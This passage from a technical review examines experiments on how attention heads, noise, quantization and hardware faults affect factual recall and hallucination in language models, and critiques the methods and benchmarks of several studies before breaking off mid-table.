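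The results also do not rule out that recall depends on particular heads. The retrieval score selects heads that copy from the prompt, and these may not be the ones that extract stored facts. Gema and colleagues take the similar decline for both sets of heads as support for the view that feed-forward layers are mainly responsible for recall. The decline is equally compatible with many heads each making a small contribution, as Chughtai and colleagues describe. A direct test would rank heads by how much they contribute to correct answers on one set of facts, mask the highest-ranked heads on another set, and compare the effect with that of masking random heads from the same layers.

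### Choosing a dose and a measure

The comparison at ten heads is more informative than the one at 100 because masking many heads causes general damage. Gema and colleagues also tested the model on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count. The unedited model followed all the instructions in 70% of prompts. Masking 100 heads reduced this to about 48% for retrieval heads and 49% for random ones. A model this damaged may fail a trivia question because it can no longer follow the instructions. With ten heads masked, the scores were 63% for retrieval heads and 69% for random ones, so masking retrieval heads already caused some selective harm. This makes sense because retrieval heads draw on the prompt, which includes the instructions.

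Correlation is a poor summary of these experiments. On NQ-Swap, the correlation between the number of masked heads and accuracy was −0.64 for retrieval heads and −0.94 for random heads, although masking retrieval heads reduced accuracy far more. Nearly all of that reduction came from masking the first ten retrieval heads, and accuracy recovered slightly between 10 and 40. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so this sudden drop and plateau produced a weaker correlation despite the larger effect.

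Some measures of news summary quality can miss the damage from masking heads. Masking the top ten retrieval heads lowered the score on factKB, a trained model that rates whether a summary is consistent with its source, from 47.6 to 36.6. ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 19.9 to 20.5, and BERTScore hardly changed, because these measures assess similarity to a reference summary in wording and meaning, and the summaries remained similar. Masking ten random heads lowered factKB to 44.5, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The extra harm from masking retrieval heads is therefore about 1.6 standard deviations, which is much weaker evidence than NQ-Swap provides.

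General damage to a model can even raise its score on a benchmark. MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase, such as an instruction to end a proverb in an unusual way. Masking 100 random heads raised accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%. Gema and colleagues suggest that some of these heads hinder the task. A simpler explanation is that masking weakens the model's memory for set phrases, so the model is less likely to complete them in the usual way.

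Written reasoning seems to depend on retrieval heads mainly when it has to use information in the prompt, which narrows Wu and colleagues' finding. With documents available, masking 100 retrieval heads cut the score on MuSiQue from 69.8% to 23.3%, while masking random heads cut it only to 44.8%. Without documents, masking the top 20 retrieval heads did not lower the score, and masking 100 heads lowered it from 14.6% to 7.3% for retrieval heads and 7.4% for random heads.

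### Using the damaged model to correct the intact one

The decoding method DeCoRe puts the selective damage to practical use. At each step, it runs the intact model and a copy with masked retrieval heads, then favours tokens that the intact model finds more probable than the damaged copy does:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{intact}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x)\big]$$

In the main version, $\alpha$ is the entropy of the intact model's prediction, so the correction is stronger when the model is less certain.

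With ten masked heads, this raised NQ-Swap accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter model from 60.6% to 66.1%, while using ten random heads for the contrast lowered it to 59.7%. TriviaQA accuracy stayed at about 56%. With 100 heads masked in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, NQ-Swap accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.8% and TriviaQA accuracy barely changed (74.8% to 74.6%). Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit for factual recall is marginal. The selective effect on reading thus extends to a much larger model, although the masking tables with random controls cover only the smaller one. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) masks retrieval heads to generate unfaithful answers as training data, which teach a model to distinguish faithful answers from unfaithful ones.

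### Self-repair

Removing one head often has less effect than its contribution to the answer would suggest, because later parts of the model change what they write. This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Let $c_h$ be the removed head's direct contribution to the logit of "Paris", and let $c_g$ and $c'_g$ be the contributions of a later component $g$ before and after the removal. The logit then changes by

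$$\Delta = -c_h + \sum_{g \text{ after } h} (c'_g - c_g)$$

If a head normally contributes 2 to the logit and later components add 1.4 more than usual when it is removed, the logit falls by only 0.6. Measuring only the final logit would underestimate the head's normal contribution by 70%.

Compensation can arise in several ways. A later head might attend weakly to "France" when the state at "is" already favours "Paris", and more strongly when it doesn't. A later feed-forward layer might normally suppress a very confident answer, and suppress it less when the answer is weaker.

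Normalisation can partly compensate for a removed head even if no other component changes its output. Suppose the head's output is at right angles to the rest of the final state and half as long as it. Removing the head shortens the state, so the last normalisation step scales up what remains by about 12%. If the rest of the state had contributed 10 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" and the head had contributed 2, the lead would fall from 12 to 11.2 instead of to 10.

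Redundancy can also hide a head's importance, even when no other head changes its behaviour to make up for the removal. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", and everything else subtracts 1, which makes the lead 5. Removing either head leaves a lead of 2, so the model still answers "Paris" and exact-match accuracy doesn't change. Removing both leaves a lead of −1, and the model answers "Rome".

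Wu and colleagues describe retrieval heads as compensating for one another because a model can still retrieve part of the needle after losing some of them. This could be redundancy, self-repair or both, since the test measures what the model writes and not whether the remaining heads changed their outputs. To separate the two, a researcher can remove a head while holding all later components to their outputs from the normal run. The difference between this result and that of an ordinary removal is the amount of self-repair. Freezing components this way combines activations that would not normally occur together, but it affects the final sum in a known way.

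Self-repair also complicates comparisons between heads. Many later layers can compensate for the loss of a head in an early layer, while a head in the last layer is followed by only one feed-forward layer and the final normalisation. If removing either head has the same effect, the early one may have contributed more in the intact model. Comparing heads with randomly chosen ones from the same layers reduces this problem, because the model has similar opportunities to compensate for both sets. But if removing either a chosen head or a random one has no effect, the chosen head may still be important. Researchers should also remove groups of heads that do similar work and measure logits as well as answers.

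### Disabling one attention layer at a time

Removing a whole attention layer eliminates any redundancy among its heads. In *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2024) zeroed the outputs of all heads in one attention layer and left its feed-forward layer in place. This resembles the module knockout used to study the last subject token, but applies to every token. They tested whether the edits changed the rate of factuality hallucinations in Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

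The models answered all 817 questions in TruthfulQA and 500 from HaluEval, another collection with correct and hallucinated reference answers. The commercial model GPT-3.5-turbo judged their answers against these references. Disabling some layers near the beginning or end of a model raised accuracy slightly. Disabling layer 3 of Llama 2 raised it by about 2% on TruthfulQA, and disabling layer 13 of 18 in the smaller Gemma model raised it by about 4% on HaluEval. Mistral did not improve, although it tolerated losing some early or late layers. Disabling middle layers, such as 12 or 16 in Llama 2, lowered accuracy considerably. Li and colleagues conclude that early and late attention layers tend to convey hallucinations, while middle layers may contain factual knowledge.

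The gains are too small to support the first part of this conclusion. If 4% means 4 percentage points, the gain is 20 of 500 answers. Suppose the edit made 60 wrong answers right and 40 right answers wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues tested about 70 combinations of model, layer and dataset, so a few such results would be unsurprising even if no edit had a real benefit. Averaging repeated runs on the same questions, as they did, does not remove this uncertainty. They would need to choose the best layers on some questions and test them on others.

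The large losses from disabling middle layers are more convincing, but they do not show that those layers store facts. In the GPT-style models that Geva and colleagues studied, middle and upper attention layers carry information from the subject to the last token, so removing them could make a fact inaccessible without erasing it. Disabling layers might also damage the model's general language ability, and accuracy, the only measure here, cannot separate that damage from the loss of a fact. It would help to measure perplexity on ordinary text and to add a control that removes a random component of the same size from the residual stream.

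### What the hallucination benchmarks measure

It is also unclear how well TruthfulQA measures recall. Li and colleagues had the models write their own answers rather than choose from printed options, but a model may have stored the right answer and still repeat the misconception that a question prompts. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, Llama 2 replied that the peach state is Georgia, but with layer 8 disabled it correctly named California. Disabling the layer cannot have added this fact to the model, so it probably changed which of two stored associations determined the answer.

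Some questions hardly require knowing a fact. When asked where all roads lead, the small Gemma model first answered that they lead to the same dead end, which counted as false. After an edit, it answered "to different destinations", which counted as true.

Declining to answer can also raise the score. In the example that Li and colleagues gave the judge, "I have no comments" is among the correct answers. In Gema and colleagues' results, the unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct declined 44% of the TruthfulQA questions in this way. Its truthfulness score was 80.7% overall but 65.5% on the questions it answered. An edit that makes a model decline more often would therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

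The masking experiment on Llama 3 is direct evidence that TruthfulQA scores and factual recall can move in opposite directions. Masking 50 retrieval heads raised the score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 55.7% to 61.3% but lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 56.6% to 54.3%. Masking 50 random heads gave 56.7% on TruthfulQA and 53.2% on TriviaQA. Reported alone, the TruthfulQA result for retrieval heads would suggest that the edit made the model more truthful, and the TriviaQA result that it made the model forget. To support a claim about recall, a study needs questions that a model can answer only if it knows the fact, and it should count refusals separately.

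### Models trained without attention

Removing every attention layer from a trained transformer would isolate each token from the others, so the model could not connect "France" with "is". A more useful comparison is with a model that never had attention, such as Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a fixed-size state and updates it at each token. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, using five pairs of similarly sized models from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

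Sadi and colleagues first asked the two largest models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without any supporting text. Each model answered 3 correctly, which is a floor effect. A score of 3 out of 200 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 0.3% and 4.3%, so the test could miss a severalfold difference in recall between the two designs. They acknowledge that the test cannot rule out a smaller role for attention in recall.

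Easier questions are more informative. As a baseline for another experiment, the researchers asked all ten models for 111 better-known facts, such as national capitals, currencies and who wrote famous books. The Mamba model answered more of them correctly in every pair. The table shows the results for the four larger pairs and how many times each model repeated a false statement planted in its prompt.

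| Pythia / Mamba size | Facts known, of 111: Pythia | Facts known, of 111: Mamba | False statements repeated, of 666: Pythia | False statements repeated, of 666: Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 | 54 | 646 | 427 |
| 1B / 790M | 27 | 97 | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 | 105 | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 | 103 | 650 | 566 |

A model can evidently learn to recall common facts without attention. The size of Mamba's advantage is less certain. Pythia-1B recalled fewer facts than the much smaller Pythia-410M, so the scores probably also depend on how well each model handles the form of the question.

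In the second experiment, Sadi and colleagues hid a false statement, for example that the capital of Australia is Sydney, among 8 or 30 lines of unrelated true statements. They placed it at the beginning, middle or end, which gave six versions of each of the 111 facts. The transformers repeated the false statement almost every time. The Mamba models did so less often, and usually gave the true answer instead.

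This could mean that Mamba overlooked the planted line. To test this, Sadi and colleagues planted true statements about facts that the models did not know. In the longer texts, the 790-million-parameter Mamba repeated all 14 of these statements and the largest Mamba repeated 7 of 8, so these models could usually read a planted line. But the samples are small, and reading may be less reliable when the line conflicts with what the model already knows. The difference also remained when the researchers used only facts that both models in a pair knew. At 2.8 billion parameters, in the longer texts, Pythia repeated 264 of 279 falsehoods about such facts and Mamba repeated 210.

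Whether these answers are hallucinations depends on the definition. "Sydney" is false about the world, but it is faithful to the source, and the examples at the start of each prompt instructed the model to answer only from the text. NQ-Swap scores the same behaviour as a success. Under its rules, Pythia would score better than Mamba, which would be marked down for answering from memory too often. The two experiments therefore agree more than their scores suggest. Masking retrieval heads made Llama 3 less likely to give the answer in the document, and models without attention were also less likely to do so. Neither experiment showed a comparable, specific loss of recall.

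The agreement has limits because Pythia and Mamba differ in more than attention, and Mamba's tendency to follow the text did not change steadily with size. The models compared are all base models, with at most 3 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. Mamba also learned to recall facts without attention, whereas a trained transformer relies on attention to carry facts to the last token. Mamba's recall therefore does not show that a transformer could still recall facts after its attention layers were removed.

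## Adding random noise and rounding error

Random edits usually serve as controls for more specific ones, but they are also worth studying themselves. Engineers round keys and values to save memory, hardware faults corrupt stored numbers, and some researchers add noise to test how easily a model's answer changes. Most experiments on these errors measure general performance, and few test factual recall.

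### Turning a hidden state and changing its length

A vector has a direction and a length, and noise usually changes both. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, separated the two in Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers. One edit multiplied a token's hidden state $h$ by a factor $\alpha$, which changes only its length. The other turned the state by an angle $\theta$ towards a random direction at right angles to it, which keeps the length the same. They chose $\alpha$ and $\theta$ so that both edits moved the state by the same distance $\delta$:

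$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\|h\|}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\!\Big(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\Big)$$

For a state of length 20, a distance of 1 means making it 5% longer or shorter, or turning it by about 3 degrees.

The edits were applied to every token in layers 8 to 15. One test measured the model's loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. Another used 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and counted how often the model gave the grammatical version the higher probability. The unedited model had a loss of 4.107 and chose correctly in 89.5% of pairs.

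| Distance moved | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, state turned | Grammar accuracy, length changed | Grammar accuracy, state turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At the smallest distance, turning the state increased the loss 42.9 times as much as changing its length did. Turning it raised perplexity by 44%, compared with less than 1% for changing its length. On the grammar test, changing the length did more harm.

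Changing the hidden state's length can have such a mild effect because normalisation removes the change before each attention layer, leaving the queries, keys and values there unchanged. The change matters only because later layers' additions are then smaller relative to the existing state. Rotating the state, by contrast, changes the queries, keys and values.

To find out how much of the damage was due to changes in attention, Vardhan and Teja recorded the attention layers' outputs in a clean run and inserted them into the disturbed run. At a distance of 5, turning the state raised the loss by 3.608, and inserting the clean outputs reduced that rise to 2.583, a recovery of 28.4%. For changes of length, the recovery was 15.2%. In Pythia-1.4B, the recovery was 23.8% for turning and 2.0% for changes of length.

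They conclude that direction mainly affects which tokens attend to which. The test does not establish this, because a clean attention output contains clean values as well as clean attention weights. Restoring only the weights would show how much of the recovery comes from queries and keys. The repair also left more than 70% of the damage in place.

The two edits were equal in size only at the layer where each was made. By layer 15, the turned states were 35.9 away from their clean versions, and the rescaled states were 12.7 away. The design may explain part of this gap. The eight changes of length had random signs, so they would partly cancel and typically leave a state about 14 away. The eight turns would add up if they all went in the same direction. If they did not, the network amplified them.

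The pattern does not hold across architectures. In OPT-1.3B, changing the state's direction again increased the loss more than changing its length, but repairing attention recovered 34.4% of the damage from length changes and only 27.0% of the damage from direction changes. In TinyLlama-1.1B, changing the length did about five times as much damage as changing the direction. Vardhan and Teja suspect that TinyLlama's use of RMSNorm is responsible, but RMSNorm cancels a state's length just as LayerNorm does. TinyLlama's states may instead be shorter, in which case a change of fixed size would be larger relative to the state, and shortening a state by more than its own length would reverse its direction.

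The study measured loss and syntax, neither of which tests factual recall. Most words in a Wikipedia sentence follow from grammar and context, so the loss can rise steeply even if the model still completes "The capital of France is" correctly.

### Rounding keys and values

Many users of language models encounter rounding error without knowing it. A cache that stores each number in 4 bits can represent 16 levels, and one that uses 2 bits can represent only four. In *More for Keys, Less for Values*, Hariri, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) rounded keys and values separately and tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy with one worked example in the prompt.

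| Model | Keys 2 bits, values 2 bits | Keys 2 bits, values 4 bits | Keys 4 bits, values 2 bits | Keys 4 bits, values 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 54.7% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 75.9% | 78.3% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 77.2% | 77.5% | 86.5% | 86.7% |

Going from 4 to 2 bits lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points for values and by 9 to 32 points for keys. The larger drop may not mean that keys are more fragile, because rounding to the same number of bits can introduce much more error into keys than into values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared error on these problems was 6.445 for 2-bit keys and 0.213 for 2-bit values, a thirtyfold difference. A fair comparison would be between 2-bit values and 4-bit keys, which had a similar error of 0.257. But all four settings round the keys,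 so the effect of 4-bit keys is unknown.

Errors are larger in keys partly because a few of their entries are very large, like the massive values that Jin and colleagues erased. Suppose a key has one entry of 10 and many between −0.5 and 0.5. If all its entries are rounded to the same four levels from 0 to 10, the levels are 3.33 apart and every small entry becomes 0. Per-channel rounding instead gives each entry its own scale, based on its range across tokens, so the levels for the small entries are only 0.33 apart. According to *KVarN* (2026), an early method, KIVI, rounded keys per channel and values per token for this reason.

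*Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (2026) tested whether keys are fragile because of the choice of scale. With one scale per token, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values outperformed the reverse by an average of 10.87 percentage points. With per-channel scales for groups of keys, they did worse than the reverse by 0.25 points. Those settings also differed in other ways, but a controlled test on Qwen 2.5, which changed only how the keys were rounded, supported the same explanation. In a search for a passkey in a text of about 16,000 tokens, the advantage of giving keys 4 bits and values 2 shrank from 81.25 to 16.15 points.

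Scale does not seem to be the whole explanation, since 16 points remain. *VecInfer* (2025) likewise reports that keys stay more sensitive than values after a transformation that suppresses the large entries. The softmax may explain some of the keys' extra sensitivity, since an error in a key can move attention to the wrong token. *KVTuner* (2025) finds that rounding keys can cause this shift in particular sensitive heads, and that models differ in how much rounding they tolerate.

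*HeadQ* (2026) argues for measuring the sensitivity of keys by the effect of errors on attention scores. This would be a better measure of the noise than the length of the error, because an error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm at any size, whereas one of the same length that raises one token's score above the others could change the answer.

These results may not apply to recall of stored facts, because mathematics problems require several steps of reasoning and finding a passkey only requires reading the context. Hariri and colleagues also ran models on MMLU, which includes many factual questions, but they measured rounding errors, not accuracy. Short factual prompts should be less sensitive to errors in keys than a 16,000-token search, because fewer tokens compete for attention.

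The program's design can make such a test meaningless. If the program rounds vectors only after processing the prompt, the model has already computed the first word of its answer from exact keys and values, so no amount of rounding would change a one-word answer such as "Paris". Some methods also keep the most recent tokens at full precision, which could include an entire short question. A test of recall should therefore confirm that the model uses rounded vectors to compute its answer.

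### Hardware faults

Faulty hardware produces much less even noise. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes soft errors, in which high-energy particles or ageing silicon flip bits without damaging the chip or giving any warning. The effect depends greatly on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, flipping the last bit of 0.02 changes it by less than 1%, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into roughly $7 \times 10^{36}$.

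Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, simulated such flips in the weights of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models solved competition mathematics problems or wrote code. At low error rates, most failures were fluent answers with faulty reasoning. In mathematics, higher rates led to answers that mixed languages or stopped early, and finally to malformed or endlessly repeated tokens. In coding, the change was abrupt, and above one flip per billion bits all the failures were malformed text.

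Wen and colleagues classify all of these failures as hallucinations, but malformed text is a loss of fluency, and a reasoning error is not a failure to recall a fact. The faults may not have caused the failures seen at the lowest fault rates. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so at a rate of one in a trillion, a bit flips in only about one run in nine. Unless the count excluded mistakes the models make without any faults, most of the reasoning errors at that rate were probably mistakes of this kind.

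When Wen and colleagues confined the flips to one part of the model, attention and feed-forward weights were the most sensitive. With flips in either, the model began to produce malformed text at rates between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-8}$. Feed-forward layers contain most of the weights, so they receive more flips at the same rate, and each flip in an attention layer may do more harm. The table of token vectors at the input tolerated much higher rates. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because the model uses the table only once, at the start. The model also reads only a few of the table's rows for any one prompt, so most flips there have no effect. They did not test the query, key and value projections separately, so their results don't show whether faults in keys would do more damage than faults in values.

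### Models can detect noise

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that models can report the presence of random noise, which researchers often treat as neutral because it carries no meaning. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families.

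Each prompt contained two sentences. While the model processed one of them, the researchers disturbed the output of every attention and feed-forward layer at that sentence's tokens, then asked which sentence they had perturbed. They either added Gaussian noise or used dropout, which sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. An entry $x$ thus moves by $x$ with probability $p$ and by $xp/(1-p)$ otherwise, which gives an average squared change of

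$$p\,x^2 + (1-p)\Big(\frac{xp}{1-p}\Big)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,x^2$$

At $p = 0.5$, the disturbance is typically as large as the output itself.

All eight models located the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%, compared with 50% by chance. A control test disturbed one of two sentences in the same way but asked a simple question about content, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model had a range of strengths in which it could locate the noise and still answered at least 95% of the simple questions correctly. If the noise had merely drawn the models towards the disturbed sentence, they would have failed half of these questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the range of dropout strengths was 0.06 to 0.46, equivalent to disturbances of about 25% to 92% of the output's length.

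The models also had to judge whether single sentences had been disturbed. No model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6% of undisturbed cases. At the strongest settings, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and Gaussian noise at least 95.9% of the time, though Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well. The models answered yes at most 17.1% of the time to control questions whose right answer was no, such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise did not simply make them say yes. Most models also did not assign the disturbed sentences a lower probability as text, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the sentences looked odd.

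Naming the type of disturbance was harder. Qwen3-32B labelled strong noise as "noise" only 14.5% of the time when the alternative was "dropout", because it was strongly biased towards the word "dropout". When the options were "masking" and "jitter", it correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. Fifty control pairs, such as "X" and "Y", produced no similar pattern. Most of the models could also learn the difference from labelled examples in the prompt, and three exceeded 75% accuracy.

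A random perturbation of the right size is not necessarily a neutral control. Noise leaves a trace that later layers can use, and dropout leaves a different trace from Gaussian noise of similar strength. If noise on "France" makes a model hedge or decline to answer, the model may be responding to the noise itself rather than to a loss of information about the country. Even if the model can still answer easy questions, the noise may have affected it in other ways.

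It is unknown how much this matters for recall. Fornasiere and colleagues asked about the noise directly, and a model that can report a disturbance may still give the same answers to unrelated questions. Their simple questions also tested reading rather than stored knowledge. A researcher could check the effect on recall by adding the same noise to an irrelevant sentence before "The capital of France is". If "Paris" became less probable, noise on the word "France" would need to have a larger effect to count as evidence about how the model recalls the fact.

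### Using noise to detect false answers

Noise can also help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. If "Paris" leads the next-best answer by 5 in logits and noise typically shifts that lead by 1, the model's answer will almost never change. If a wrong answer leads by only 0.5, the same noise will change it about 31% of the time, assuming the noise is normally distributed. An answer that changes under noise probably had a small lead, and answers with small leads are more often false.

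Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, turned this idea into a method. For each question, they generate ten answers. For each answer, they draw a random vector with entries between 0 and a small maximum and add it to the feed-forward activations in roughly the top third of the layers. The vector stays the same across those layers and throughout the answer, so each answer comes in effect from a slightly different model. They also sample words at random in the usual way. They then group equivalent answers and calculate the entropy of their shares $p_j$:

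$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, while eight answers of "Paris" and two of "Lyon" give 0.50. High entropy counts as a warning that the most common answer is wrong.

The method's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares ordinary random sampling with sampling plus noise. The TriviaQA questions came without documents, so they test parametric recall.

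| Model | TriviaQA, no noise | TriviaQA, noise | GSM8K, no noise | GSM8K, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 68.65 | 69.38 | 51.36 | 57.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.40 | 78.49 | 76.53 | 82.70 |
| Phi-3 mini | 82.00 | 82.02 | 65.86 | 72.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.86 | 77.76 | 75.85 | 78.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.03 | 75.05 | 71.56 | 76.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.39 | 75.10 | 77.20 | 79.25 |

Noise helped in every case, but by less than 2 points on factual questions, compared with 2 to 7 on mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty can accumulate more over a chain of reasoning than in a short factual answer.

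For factual recall, other choices mattered as much as adding noise, or more. In Llama 3.2 3B, reordering the example questions in the prompt raised AUROC on TriviaQA to 78.33, compared with 78.49 for noise and 79.20 for both together. In Llama 2 7B, a measure based on the probabilities of the words in the answers scored 79.28 without noise, while answer entropy scored 75.05 with noise. Noise is therefore one of several ways to estimate a model's uncertainty, and for recall it adds little to the best of the others.

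Another experiment added noise to the outputs of the attention layers instead, using multiple-choice common-sense questions. AUROC rose from 67.55 to 69.10, compared with 69.95 when the noise was in the feed-forward layers. The paper attributes these results to Llama 2 7B, but elsewhere it gives that model a starting AUROC of 70.59 on the same test and lists 67.55 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The result suggests that noise in the attention layers also raises AUROC, but it is not reliable enough to show which location works better.

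The method cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If a model has incorrectly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten, and the entropy will be zero.

### Why noise does not locate a fact

A layer can be fragile simply because much of the calculation comes after it, so the layers where noise does the most harm aren't necessarily the ones that hold the facts. When Liu and colleagues compared different parts of a 32-layer model, the best noise level was 0.05 in the upper layers but only 0.01 in the lower and middle ones. They attribute the lower tolerance to the spread of errors, since noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones.

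After this adjustment, the location of the noise made little difference. AUROC was 70.03 with noise in the lower layers, 69.68 in the middle layers and 69.10 in the upper layers, compared with 67.55 without noise. If answers become unstable wherever noise is added, instability indicates how weakly the model favors an answer, but not which layer supplied it.

Noise can show how large an error a model tolerates, and whether one kind of vector is more fragile than another at the same noise level. These results help engineers decide how many bits to give keys and values. Locating a fact requires more specific evidence, because noise in the keys of a head that only carries information from "France" to the last token could remove "Paris" as effectively as noise in the layer that supplied the answer. Causal tracing also adds noise, but its evidence about location comes from restoring clean states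 one at a time.

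## Strengthening heads and steering their outputs

If removing an attention head can make a model fail to recall a fact, strengthening the head might improve recall. Researchers have tried scaling a head's output and adding a new vector to it. In most of the scaling experiments, the prompt contains a false statement, and the model either repeats it or gives the answer it learned in training. An edit that produces more true answers in such a test may have strengthened recall, or it may only have weakened copying from the prompt.

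### Scaling a single head

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They counted an answer containing "Warsaw" as memorised and one containing "London" as in-context. Pythia models gave the memorised answer more often when the country or the false capital was common in their training text. Larger models also gave it more often.

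To find heads that influence the choice, they used direct logit attribution on 200 prompts to measure how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b contributed to the logit difference between the two cities. They then multiplied the value vectors of the most promising heads by a factor $\alpha$, and kept the heads and factors that changed the most answers. This scaling leaves the attention pattern unchanged, so the head's output is $\alpha$ times as large.

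The most successful edit multiplied the output of one "memory head" in layer 15 by a negative number, $\alpha$. The main text gives $\alpha$ as −0.7, but plots in the appendix are labelled −1.5. A negative factor reverses the head's effect, which changes the result more than removing the head would. Suppose the head adds 3 to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London" and everything else subtracts 1, so the lead is 2. Removing the head makes the lead −1, while multiplying its output by −0.7 makes it −3.1.

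Over the full set of prompts, this edit raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Recall was much harder to strengthen, and amplifying the memory head raised memorised answers only to 50%. Amplifying a separate "in-context head" raised in-context answers by 12 percentage points and lowered memorised answers by about 20 points, so more answers contained neither city.

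The large effect of the negative factor is only partly a switch from memory to context. Memorised answers fell by 39 points while in-context answers rose by 60, so about a third of the gain came from answers that had originally named neither city. Many of these had only repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The edit also increased the number of answers that began with "The capital of" and the country's name, from 7,961 to 57,440. Once the model starts to repeat the false sentence from the prompt, "London" is the natural way to finish it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the edit may encourage copying in general, but say that this needs further tests.

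The edit also failed on other kinds of fact. On CounterFact, using the same heads and factors made both memorised and in-context answers less common and invalid answers more common. Yu and colleagues describe no control with random heads, so it is unclear from the results on capitals how unusual the memory head is. They did find a second head, in layer 11, with a similar effect.

### Attention to one false word

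Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the same conflict with a wider range of facts. They built 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B from CounterFact. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small continued with the false answer given in the prompt, such as "Google" here, in 96% of cases.

Two heads in GPT-2, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of the contributions that favoured the true answer over the false one. Removing both cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues call this share "factual recall", but it measures how often the model gives the fact despite the false statement. The drop does not show that GPT-2 would fail to complete "iPhone was developed by" without that statement.

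Both heads attend strongly to "Google" and not to "iPhone". They favour "Apple" mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". If so, making them attend even more to the false word should produce more true answers. The researchers tested this by multiplying a single attention weight in each head, the one from the last token to the false word. If the word is at position $j$, the head output changes by

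$$\Delta o = (\alpha - 1)\,a_j\,v_j$$

This is equivalent to multiplying the value of "Google" by $\alpha$ for that one reader. A weight of 0.6 multiplied by 5 becomes 3, so the weights no longer add up to one, which no change to a query or key could cause.

With $\alpha = 5$, the share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50% in GPT-2 and from 30% to about 50% in Pythia-6.9B, where the edit covered three heads. This edit looks far more successful than the attempt to strengthen the memory head. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their broader set of topics, the wording of their prompts, or the narrower edit could explain the difference.

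### What two reproductions found

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the work in 2025. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues confirmed the main effect and varied the wording of the two sentences. The table shows the percentage of true answers from GPT-2 small for different values of $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ is the unedited model.

| First sentence | Second sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
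|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone was developed by Google. | iPhone was developed by | 0.7 | 4.1 | 13.8 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 0.7 |
| Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. | iPhone was developed by | 5.1 | 21.9 | 49.0 | 76.5 | 54.3 | 0.1 |
| Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. | Consider iPhone. It was developed by | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 29.0 | 44.8 | 0.6 |

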